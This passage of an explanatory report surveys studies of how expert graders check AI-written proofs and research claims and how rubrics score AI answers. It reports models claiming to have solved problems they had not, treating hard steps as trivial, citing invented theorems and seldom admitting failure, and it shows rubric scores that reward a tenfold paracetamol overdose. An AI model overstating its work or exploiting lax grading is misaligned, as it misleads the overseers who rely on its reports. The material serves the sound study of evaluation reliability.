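To join the main phase, labelers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a test of 30 questions whose wrong steps the researchers had already identified. Each of the ten rounds that followed included 10 to 20 hidden test problems. The researchers removed labelers whose performance dropped too far, and used the results to prepare teaching material about common mistakes.

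Lightman and colleagues gave the labelers the correct final answers but no reference solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one method. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended in a right one. The final answers therefore helped more than they would in most contractors' work. A labeler who saw a wrong final answer knew that the solution contained a mistake and could keep looking until she found it, whereas someone checking a proof that may well be right doesn't know when to stop.

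Step labels also depend on a rule for statements that are true but unproved. *LeanPRM* (2026), a project that trains models to check proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Line 2 of the rectangle proof would probably count as an error under both rules, because the whole argument depends on it. The rules would differ on a true remark that the writer could easily have proved but didn't.

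At three successive points in its training, LeanPRM's model flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench did in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The researchers suspect the different rules explain this but have not tested it. If they are right, two careful contractors could label the same proof differently even if both understood the mathematics.

### Experts grading whole proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the hardest high-school contests in the country. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems four times. All four judges had been in a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year. Two judges then independently graded each solution from 0 to 7.

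The contest doesn't publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the team took solutions from a mathematics forum, checked them and wrote its own schemes. The first problem was about the digits of a large number. A solution earned 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rearranging the formula into one that was easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for finishing the argument. Judges could also give points for a good approach that the scheme hadn't anticipated.

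Most of the models scored below 5%, and the best scored about 30%. Those scores are long out of date, but the errors are still instructive. The answers almost always included a claim to have solved the problem. They often treated a crucial step as trivial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited plausible theorems that the judges could not find. The published scores average the two judges' marks, so readers can't see whether the judges disagreed.

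Dekoninck and colleagues measured agreement between judges. Thirteen judges with similar backgrounds spent four weeks grading 5,062 proofs, written by six models for 1,010 competition problems. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a reason, and could consult a reference solution when one was available. They could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

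The judges approved any proof that would have earned at least 5 points out of 7, so a small, easily fixed error was acceptable. The instructions told them to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, and to assume that the model could not prove that step. They also had to reject proofs that left out heavy algebra, extended a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that a quick search could not find.

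Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues used this to estimate *p*, the share of verdicts that a single judge gets wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

and *p* is about 5%.

The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. If every disagreement had arisen that way, each judge would have approved about 9% of the wrong proofs, since roughly 57% of the proofs were wrong. The programmers in Wen's experiment did far worse, approving about 30% of wrong programs even before the disputed training.

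But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proofs contain a convincing error and the judges make no mistakes on the other 700. If each judge misses a convincing error 20% of the time, exactly one of the two misses it in 96 proofs (300 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so they agree on 90.4% of the 1,000. If each misses it 80% of the time, they still agree on 90.4%, but each judge's overall error rate is 24% instead of 6%.

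An error rate of 24% is hard to believe for judges this good, especially with reference solutions, but the true rate could still be well above 5%. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems from the AI model o4-mini, which may have led both of them to look for errors in the same places. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts, so the list probably didn't influence them much. The judges could also decline proofs, which may have removed some of the hardest ones from the comparison.

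The study's table of graders lists "human" at 90.4%, just above GPT-5 at 89.3%. These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. The human figure is the agreement between two judges, and GPT-5's is its agreement with the human verdicts.

### Marks from 0 to 7

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts grade 48 solutions to the same 2025 olympiad problems. The team made these solutions by inserting errors into correct proofs. The experts worked independently, with the marking scheme and a reference solution on screen beside each proof. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one mark for each solution.

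| Difference between the two marks | Share of the 48 solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| At most 1 point | 85% |
| At most 2 points | 94% |

On three solutions the experts differed by three points or more, even with a marking scheme and a reference solution.

The 58% cannot be compared directly with the 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus, because two people have more ways to disagree on an eight-mark scale than when choosing between correct and incorrect. They may notice the same error but disagree about how much of the later argument it spoils. This disagreement matters most near a pass mark. With the pass mark of 5 that Dekoninck and colleagues used, two experts who gave a proof 4 and 5 would reach opposite verdicts.

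The planted errors may have been easier to find than errors a model makes on its own. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often, partly because these were easy to spot. In a second exercise, experts graded 50 solutions in which an AI model had planted the errors. The experts gave the same mark to only 51% of the solutions, but their marks never differed by more than one point.

### New problems without a reference solution

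Contractors often work on newly written problems. Besides the model's solution, they may have only the problem writer's, which could be wrong, or none at all. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that most real uses of proof grading lack a reference solution and a marking scheme, and that writing a good scheme without a solution is difficult.

A grader with a correct reference solution knows that the claim is true and where the difficulty lies. If a step labeled trivial in the model's answer takes a page in the reference, she knows where to look. Without the reference, she has to find the hard step herself, which can take almost as long as solving the problem.

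A grader in a hurry may test the doubtful claim on a few examples instead. For the rectangle, she could try 6 by 4 and 7 by 3, get areas of 24 and 21, and conclude that the square is best. She would be right, but she would not have checked the proof. On a harder problem, she might approve a claim that fails only in cases she hadn't tried, just as Wen's programmers approved code that passed a few simple tests.

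The rule against unproved "trivial" steps is more useful here, because a grader can check whether a proof establishes a step without knowing the solution. A contractor could reject line 2 of the rectangle proof even if she didn't know the largest area. The rule will lead graders to reject some correct but terse proofs, and they still need enough experience to judge what is obvious. Even so, it seems worthwhile for a vendor whose main worry is false approvals.

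Citations are harder to check. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, usually when it seemed stuck. G8 is a geometry problem, but one of these solutions was to a problem about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. A quick search would confirm that G8 exists, but a grader would have to read it to discover that it has nothing to do with queues.

The models were instructed to flag any step they were unsure of, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3.

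None of these studies had people grade the same proofs with and without a reference solution, so it is unclear how much accuracy falls without one. Most of the problems in the Open Proof Corpus were at high-school level. The 5% estimate is therefore probably too optimistic for a contractor who checks new, more advanced mathematics on her own.

### What a proof assistant can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so a writer cannot get past a gap with "clearly". One widely used proof assistant is Lean. Here is a Lean proof about the rectangle, with *a* and *b* for the length and width:

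```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 10) : a * b ≤ 25 := by
  have hb : b = 10 - a := by linarith
  rw [hb]
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 5)]
```

The first line is the statement that if two real numbers add up to 10, their product is at most 25. The other lines replace *b* with 10 − *a* and use the fact that the square of *a* − 5 is never negative. A contractor doesn't have to check these lines because Lean checks them.

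She does have to read the first line, because Lean cannot check whether it is the statement she wanted. The line states that the area never exceeds 25, but not that any rectangle reaches 25, so it answers only half of the original question. If the line had 30 instead of 25, it would still be true and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much checking a computer can take over. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude.

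According to the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof was 17 million lines long, and after several independent checks they certified it as correct the day after its release. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines by computer.

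People still have to check that such a proof proves the intended statement. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement matches this, that its definition of the zeta function is the usual one, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. If the definition were slightly wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof about a different function. These checks take expertise, but far less reading than checking the proof itself would.

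The practical difficulty for contractors is that somebody must first write the proof in Lean, which was a serious obstacle in 2025. The best specialised model that Dekoninck and colleagues tested wrote Lean proofs for fewer than 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83%. Models have since become much better at Lean, so a vendor could reasonably ask for formal versions of many more answers and pay contractors to check the statements. Those contractors would need to read Lean as well as know the mathematics.

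A correct mathematical step can fail a Lean check. In one example from *LeanPRM*, a step correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*. The Lean translation wrote the theorem's name in a form that the installed library did not accept, so the check failed and the project labeled the step a misapplied theorem. A contractor would still have to read a rejected step to find out whether the error was in the mathematics or only in the translation.

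Most expert contractors have no tool like Lean. A doctor cannot use Lean to check a chemotherapy dose, because nobody has a formal definition of a safe dose for a particular child.

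## Tests of PhD specialists with hidden known answers

Most specialist claims can't be formalized in Lean, so a checker has to find and read published research to settle them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well PhD specialists do this in their own research fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others to count the specialists' mistakes.

The claims came from deep research reports, which AI agents write after searching the web and combining many sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check.

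### Recruitment, pay and planted errors

The researchers, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, first tried to check such reports themselves. Specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning were slower and made more mistakes on reports about the closely related subject of retrieval, where a model looks up documents before it answers. When a second person from a slightly different speciality checked the same claims, that person often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

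For the main study, the team therefore let specialists choose their own subjects. All were PhD students who had reviewed papers and published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area. The team preferred students to professors because senior researchers in the pilot had often paid less attention to detail. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

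Each specialist wrote six research questions. Three AI systems (OpenAI's, Google's and one built on the open model Qwen-32B) answered two questions each. The specialist then picked one report from each system, choosing the ones they felt most confident checking. The paper doesn't give the number of specialists, but its test set has 15 reports, which implies five specialists with three reports each.

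The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average and knew they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay. The project took more than 400 hours, including in-house annotators' work on five computer science reports. That averages about 25 minutes for each of the 944 claims, including about 17 minutes on the first, unaided check. By comparison, some raters in the union survey had five minutes for a whole task.

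The team sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring claims that were central to its argument or that an AI checker had flagged as probably wrong. About a quarter of the items the specialists saw were gold items, which were planned to include four false claims for every true one. The final test set has 621 claims, including 143 gold items, of which 120 are false.

For the true gold items, the team chose narrow claims whose cited source clearly supported them. They made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports, following a list of 22 kinds of error that AI systems make when they collect sources, analyse them or generalise from them. Here is one example of each group, in shortened form:

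| Stage | Original claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Guo et al. describe how mobile DNA spreads acquired antibiotic resistance; Forsberg et al. describe natural resistance genes that move less | The same two findings, with the authors swapped |
| Analysing | About one bacterial cell in 1,000 in typical soils affected by people carries a resistance gene | One cell in 300 |
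| Generalising | Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in 245 Duolingo learners | Persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

### What the 60.8% score means

The unaided specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 gold items (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. Huang and colleagues don't break the result down by kind of error, so it is unknown whether the specialists most often missed swapped sources, wrong numbers or exaggerated conclusions.

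Someone who marked every gold item "unsupported" without reading it would have been right on 120 of 143 (84%), or on 80% at the planned ratio. The specialists did much worse, if the researchers scored them the way this comparison assumes.

Specialists could mark a claim supported, contradictory (a reliable source refutes it) or inconclusive (the evidence is missing or too weak). When Huang and colleagues score AI checkers, they merge the last two labels into "unsupported". They don't say whether they did the same for the specialists. If they kept the labels separate, a specialist who marked a false claim inconclusive instead of contradictory would have been counted as wrong despite rejecting it. The specialists would then have accepted fewer false claims than their score suggests.

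If they did merge the labels, the published figures set limits on the false approval rate. The specialists gave 56 wrong verdicts. Only 23 gold items were true, so at most 23 of those verdicts rejected true claims and at least 33 approved false ones. If the specialists recognised every true claim, all 56 were false approvals. They therefore approved between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims, or 28 to 47%. That is close to the rate for Wen's students and freelancers before the disputed training, even though these specialists had chosen the subject and had more time.

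The 84% comparison makes the specialists look worse than they would in ordinary work. Marking every claim "unsupported" scores well on the gold items only because most of them are false. Of the other 478 claims, 27% have a final label of "unsupported", so the same strategy would be right about a quarter of the time.

If the specialists approved 21 of the 23 true gold items and 54 of the 120 false ones, they would have given 56 wrong verdicts. At those rates, they would judge about 81% of the ordinary claims correctly, and about 15% of the claims they approved would be wrong.

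The sample is also small. With 143 gold items, the 60.8% has a margin of error of about eight points, or more if the five specialists differed a lot from one another.

The strictness of the task probably caused some of the errors. A sentence counts as supported only if sources back every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. A specialist who recognises the main point as true and skims the rest will approve the sentence about soil bacteria, because resistance genes are common in soil. Rejecting a claim also took slightly more work, since the specialist had to choose an error category. Time may have mattered too, because a specialist with 120 claims to check can't spend hours on each.

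### Planted errors and real ones

The 60.8% describes how people handle planted errors, so its usefulness depends on how closely those errors resemble the ones AI systems make on their own. Huang and colleagues modelled the planted errors on real failures, and some are very similar to real ones. For example, one genuine report on HIV prevention said the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injection to daily pills. The specialist found that the trial was not due to finish until December 2025 and that the cited press release never mentioned it. Like the swapped authors in the table, this is a finding attached to the wrong source.

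Each planted error is based on an original sentence with a definite source, so a checker who opens the right paper will find the contradiction. But to reject the claim about PILLAR, the specialist had to establish that a result did not exist. Another report called reinforcement learning the "most promising approach" for scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. No single paper could settle that claim, so the specialist read recent reviews, found no consensus and marked it inconclusive.

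Real errors can also be easier to catch than planted ones. A public health researcher may immediately find a system's invented result odd, while a planted error changes a few words in an otherwise correct sentence. But some planted errors carried clues. The altered sentence about soil bacteria lost the link that had followed the original, which might have made a specialist suspicious or just left them without a link to open.

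So the false approval rate for real errors could be higher or lower. Huang and colleagues could not measure it in the same way, because their only answers for the ordinary claims were the specialists' own revised verdicts. Ordinary claims may also be less clear-cut. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), a study of models trained on scientific publications, annotators struggled to agree even on which claims were worth checking.

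### When an AI checker disputes a verdict

In the second half of the study, the specialists' first verdicts became a provisional answer key, which AI checkers then challenged. Each round had the same steps:

1. An AI checker searched the literature and reached its own verdict on every claim.
2. Where it disagreed with the current label, it submitted a written case with evidence.
3. The specialist compared that case with the existing one and accepted the change only if the new case was stronger.
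4. Accepted changes went into the key, and a stronger AI checker challenged the revised version in the next round.

The specialists did not know how good each AI checker was, and their instructions warned that both it and they could be wrong. After the first audit, their accuracy on the gold items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%. It reached about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. (The "four rounds" in the paper's account include the unaided one.)

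Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a summary for general readers, attributes the improvement to the change of task. A specialist working from scratch must find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can concentrate on "comparing two concrete cases".

The results of the first audit show how this worked. The paper gives them as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of gold items:

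| Specialist's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Specialist's verdict after the audit | Gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

Specialists working with the AI checker got 115 gold items right, compared with 87 for unaided specialists and 104 for the checker alone. They switched to the right verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where only the checker had been right, and kept the right verdict in 19 of the 23 where only they had been right.

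The specialists and the AI checker did so well together because they missed different things. The specialists were wrong on 39% of the gold items and the AI checker on 27%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 15 of the 143 items, and they were both wrong on 16. At least for planted errors, their mistakes were close to independent, which layered review between similar people rarely achieves.

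The 16 shared mistakes also show the limit of the method. A specialist acts only when the AI checker disputes a label, so when both had accepted the same false claim, nothing prompted the specialist to reconsider it. None of the 16 improved in that round, and correcting them required a stronger checker that disputed the labels.

### How far to trust the 90.9%

The specialists saw the same claims in every round, so by the third audit they knew the reports well and had already read many of the sources. Some of their improvement may have come from checking claims a second time, and they also knew from the disputes which claims to recheck. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an AI checker, so they can't separate these effects from the value of the written cases.

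Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers revealed the gold items only about a month after the audits, and until then the specialists did not know which claims were tests. Once they saw the items and how the team had made them, they agreed with the answer on all but one (99.3%). This supports the key, although people who have just been shown how an error was inserted are bound to find it more convincing than people who have to discover it.

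Later gains may also owe more to the AI checker than to the specialists. The third checker, built on GPT-5, scored 87.2% alone on the full test set. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the specialists had by then changed some of the labels based on its suggestions. Still, accepting most of such a checker's suggestions would have produced a much better answer key than the original. The first audit is better evidence of the specialists' own judgement, since they clearly improved on a checker that was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

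People could still catch errors the AI checkers missed. One of the computer science reports stated that some researchers train reward models to judge long texts, and it cited a paper. The AI checker opened the paper, found a sentence that said this about an earlier study, and approved the claim. A human annotator checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing models as judges and had not trained any.

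The three audits together took only about a third of the specialists' total time. The specialists examined 621 claims at first, then 361, 247 and 182 in the audits. Huang and colleagues used the recorded decisions to calculate that final accuracy would have been 85.3% if the specialists had settled a random half of the disputes, and 89.5% if they had settled a random three-quarters. A vendor that can re-check only some of its work would probably do better to choose claims on which an AI checker disagrees than to sample from all claims.

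Requiring a second AI checker to agree with the specialist before any label changed did not help much. Accuracy rose by about two points in the second audit but fell slightly in the third, because the rule also blocked good corrections.

### Length, formality and the number of references

Every report in DeepFact was long, formal and full of references, and the planted errors did not change this. A checker who took these features as signs of accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the altered sentences.

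In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues found signs that academics do rely on such features. The team consisted of four doctoral candidates and two professors in communication technology at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. Three of them evaluated responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two others analysed the evaluations, and the sixth ran the chatbots and removed their names. The three rounds had 10, 7 and 6 prompts, about current events and everyday problems, not scholarly research. In the first two rounds, the evaluators answered a series of questions about each response, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, they only had to report errors.

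The evaluators tended to treat more references as a sign of credibility, whether or not the references were real or relevant. They were also more satisfied with longer answers. One complained that "the response is too brief" about an answer that the analysts considered clear and complete. Gemini's answer about the rights of bus passengers was 1,551 words long, four times the length of Le Chat's. The analysts thought the extra length didn't improve the answer, but the evaluators didn't always object to it.

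The questions in the third round were about things that did not exist. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes from other UNESCO documents anyway. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, even though they knew the purpose of the study and their only task by then was to find errors.

This evidence is only suggestive. Three evaluators are too few for percentages, and their own colleagues interpreted their scores. Oliveira and colleagues also did not vary the length or references of the same answer, which they would have needed to do to measure the effect on scores. Longer answers sometimes deserve higher scores because they contain more useful information.

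The evaluators' habits would be understandable even in careful people, because nobody can look up everything, and a dense list of references in a good journal article usually means that the author has read them. That inference fails with a language model, which can produce a reference as easily as any other sentence.

### References that experts do not check

Expertise doesn't necessarily lead people to check references. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, judge answers about their own papers. Each participant chose three papers and wrote twelve questions about them, and a system built on the small open model Mixtral answered from the text of the papers.

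In two-hour sessions, the scientists read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought. All ten compared answers with the papers, and they looked closely at numbers, tables and equations. But when an answer included full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. Others found wrong citations by accident, including one scientist who noticed errors in their own name.

The scientists then rechecked the answers using a checklist of 34 questions based on errors found in an earlier phase of the project. This time, many more of them noticed invented citation details. The paper counts eight such scientists in its table but names five in its text. Some errors from the earlier phase were obvious, such as citations to page 13 of a ten-page article and to the nineteenth table of a paper with only four tables.

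The checklist always came last, so a second look could explain part of the difference. However, only one scientist had mentioned invented numbers in the first part and only one had mentioned invented terms, and no others did in the second. That makes it more likely that the scientists overlooked the citations because nobody had asked about them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists did not know models often invent references, and that checking bibliographic details was a burden in a time-limited session. The scientists also found the checklist tiring.

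Mixtral was an old model when the study appeared, and current models probably invent fewer references. That could make the habit of skipping the references worse, since people miss errors more often when they are rare. The participants were also unpaid volunteers. A contractor instructed to open every source should do better, if her time target allows it.

In DeepFact, checking the reference was sometimes the only way to find the error. Both findings in the sentence about Guo and Forsberg are true, and both papers exist, but the sentence misstates who found what. An environmental engineer who knew the subject well could still approve it.

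The NASA scientists were much better at noticing what an answer had left out. Without a checklist, eight of the ten pointed out answers that missed a paper's main point. One had asked how diffractive optics are made and was told about their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it did not answer the question. The scientists were judging summaries of their own work, so they knew what should have been there. Most contractors lack that knowledge, and one scientist worried that a reader who had not studied the paper closely would never know that the system had ignored an important section.

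## Rubrics and how far experts agree when they use them

Like the checklist in the NASA study, a rubric gives a grader specific points to check. A wrong answer can score well if the expert who wrote the rubric left the error off it, or if the grader, usually an AI model, misjudges an item.

### How experts write a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scale AI had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions in law and finance. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. The experts drew the questions from real work and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for grading the answers to each one.

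Every criterion had to be correct, cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything the grader needed. For Anna's condo, "Names the correct deadline" would break the last rule, because a grader who doesn't know the deadline can't apply it. "Warns that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027" would be acceptable. Together, the criteria were supposed to cover every aspect of a perfect answer without counting anything twice.

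Experts then weighted each criterion by choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and a whole number of points within that level. Points range from 10 to −10, with negative points for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

For PRBench, a second expert edited each rubric and sent its writer feedback, software checked it against the rules, and the team reviewed a random sample by hand. Independent experts then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9% of them. A typical rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so the experts disagreed with about one per rubric. However, an expert who agrees with every listed criterion may still not notice that one is missing.

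A second expert is more likely to find gaps in a rubric by using it. For *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, one expert drafted each rubric and another tried it on all six tasks that shared it. They fixed any omissions or conflicts before grading the agents. Preparing the 120 tasks, with their files, reference answers and rubrics, took about 1,200 hours. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, had three lawyers work on each question in separate rounds and paid each of them $44 to $74 for a reference answer and rubric.

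### How an answer gets its score

The usual formula, which Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, give for medical benchmarks, is

score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points

Faults count as criteria with negative points, so an answer that commits one loses points. Some benchmarks raise a negative score to zero.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old who has a fever and weighs 14 kilograms. A doctor writes this invented rubric:

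| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the dose depends on the child's weight | 8 |
| Gives a dose in milligrams | 5 |
| Gives the minimum time between doses | 5 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 9 |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for young children | −10 |

A model's answer explains that the dose depends on weight and recommends doses of 2,100 milligrams at least four hours apart. It lists the warning signs, recommends fluids and doesn't mention aspirin. It earns all 30 points. But the usual maximum for a single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 210 milligrams for this child. The answer recommends ten times as much, and repeated doses of that size could destroy the child's liver.

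Another answer, with the right dose but no mention of fluids, would score 27 out of 30, or 90%. Training on these scores would push the model towards the dangerous answer.

The second criterion rewards an answer for giving a dose, whether or not the dose is safe. If the doctor had written "Gives a single dose of no more than 210 milligrams", the dangerous answer would lose only 5 points and still score 83%. A further deduction of 10 points for a toxic dose would bring it down to 50%. Under this formula, a fatal mistake lowers the score only by the points the rubric's author assigned to it. Some rubrics contain few deductions. Those in *FinProBench* (2026), another financial benchmark, have a median of 43 criteria and a median of 3 deductions.

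A doctor grading the answer by hand would probably notice the dose, but she could not record it in the score unless the project let her add a criterion or reject the answer.

### What rubrics make easier

Most lines in the table are easy to check. A grader needs no medical training to see whether an answer mentions fluids, and if two doctors give different totals, a reviewer can see which line they disagreed on.

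*FrontierFinance* (2026) tests AI agents on long financial tasks. An AI grader's scores had a correlation of 0.204 with the experts' grades when it graded without the experts' rubric, and 0.627 when it used the rubric. Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, since someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for grading without the rubric. When the human graders disagreed, it was more often about whether others could verify and maintain the financial model an agent had built, and rarely about whether a number was correct.

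It also seems worth paying experts to write the rubrics. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones made AI graders about 27% more accurate on one benchmark.

All of this evidence is about AI graders. None of these studies had experts judge the same answers with and without a rubric, so it is unclear how much a rubric improves a contractor's own verdicts.

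### Errors that no criterion names

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 500 of its questions to test how often rubrics miss clinical errors. OpenAI's o3 answered them. Another model then inserted one error, such as a wrong dose or diagnosis, into a copy of each answer and changed as little else as possible. An AI grader scored both versions against the physicians' rubric.

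The two versions most often got the same score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the altered version only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On HealthBench Professional, a related set of questions with an average of about two criteria each instead of eleven, the result was close to chance.

Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the pairs, two people to a pair, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, such as a blood pressure target that is too high, but these were among the errors the rubrics caught least well.

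Farrow and colleagues think this is because rubric writers can foresee only some errors. A doctor can predict that a bad answer might tell a patient with chest pain to wait, and write a criterion about it, but she can't list every number an answer might get wrong or every extra diagnosis it might add.

Criteria that state specific facts do help. In another experiment, with 490 pairs of right and wrong medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed such criteria from detailed rubrics. Among the wrong answers that were hardest to detect, the share that scored the same as the right answer rose from 3.6% to 39%. They also added a criterion for each kind of error they had planted. The one for invented evidence caught 91% of cases, but it led the grader to reject real studies, especially ones published after the grader's training data ended.

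The errors were planted and the graders were AI models, so the rates may differ for mistakes a model makes on its own. The original answers may also have contained errors. But most of the rubrics had no item covering the planted error, so a human grader who followed them strictly would have had the same trouble.

Rubrics appear to do better at covering the weaknesses experts find in research papers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics before they saw any AI-generated papers. On one set of questions, the rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that experts identified when they later reviewed papers. For scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to an average of 89% per paper, and to 75% when criticisms were pooled across papers. The pooled figure is lower because the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms in papers that drew many, so the worst papers benefit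 most from the gaps.

### Mistakes in the criteria

A correct criterion can also distort the score. Suppose the doctor writes a 9-point criterion, "Lists at least one of these warning signs: stiff neck, trouble breathing, a rash that does not fade". An answer that names only the rash gets all 9 points. If she splits the criterion into three worth 3 points each, the same answer gets 3 points, and if it meets every other criterion, its total score falls from 100% to 80%.

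Dixit and Hosseini tested this on HealthBench Professional by splitting the physicians' combined criteria and having AI models regrade the same answers. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained them. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores because answers could then earn partial credit. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change, so this fault matters more for judging whether an answer is good enough than for choosing between models. The physicians may also have meant exactly what they wrote, since one warning sign is sometimes enough.

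Other rubrics reward long answers. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, the experts' rubrics in FrontierFinance contain many facts that the question did not ask for. An answer that includes everything remotely relevant would score well on them, even if a client would prefer a shorter one.

The points are often one person's opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining why some count more than others or formally linking them to medical evidence. *GAPS* presents a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, so the criticism helps its case, but in the paracetamol example the weights do decide which answer ranks higher.

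Factual mistakes do more damage in a rubric than in a single verdict. If the doctor writes 21 milligrams instead of 210, every grader who follows the rubric will mark the correct dose wrong. During training, a model may write thousands of answers to the same question, and all of them will be graded against the wrong dose.

### How often experts agree

OpenAI had 262 physicians from 60 countries help develop HealthBench, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey. It also asked physicians to grade answers, to find out how consistently they applied the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades, given by 186 physicians. For each grade, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer and marked whether the answer met one of 34 criteria shared by many conversations.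 Nearly every case had exactly two graders.

The graders agreed in 77.5% of cases, but physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree about 65% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's own figures of 55 to 75% for agreement between physicians. These lower figures probably come from a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

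Most of the variation in verdicts depended on the particular answer and criterion. Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, explained 2.4% of the variation, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was also 13% where the medicine itself was unsettled. This is surprising, since experts seem most likely to disagree about open questions. Perhaps physicians who know a question is open can still agree on whether an answer presents it as open.

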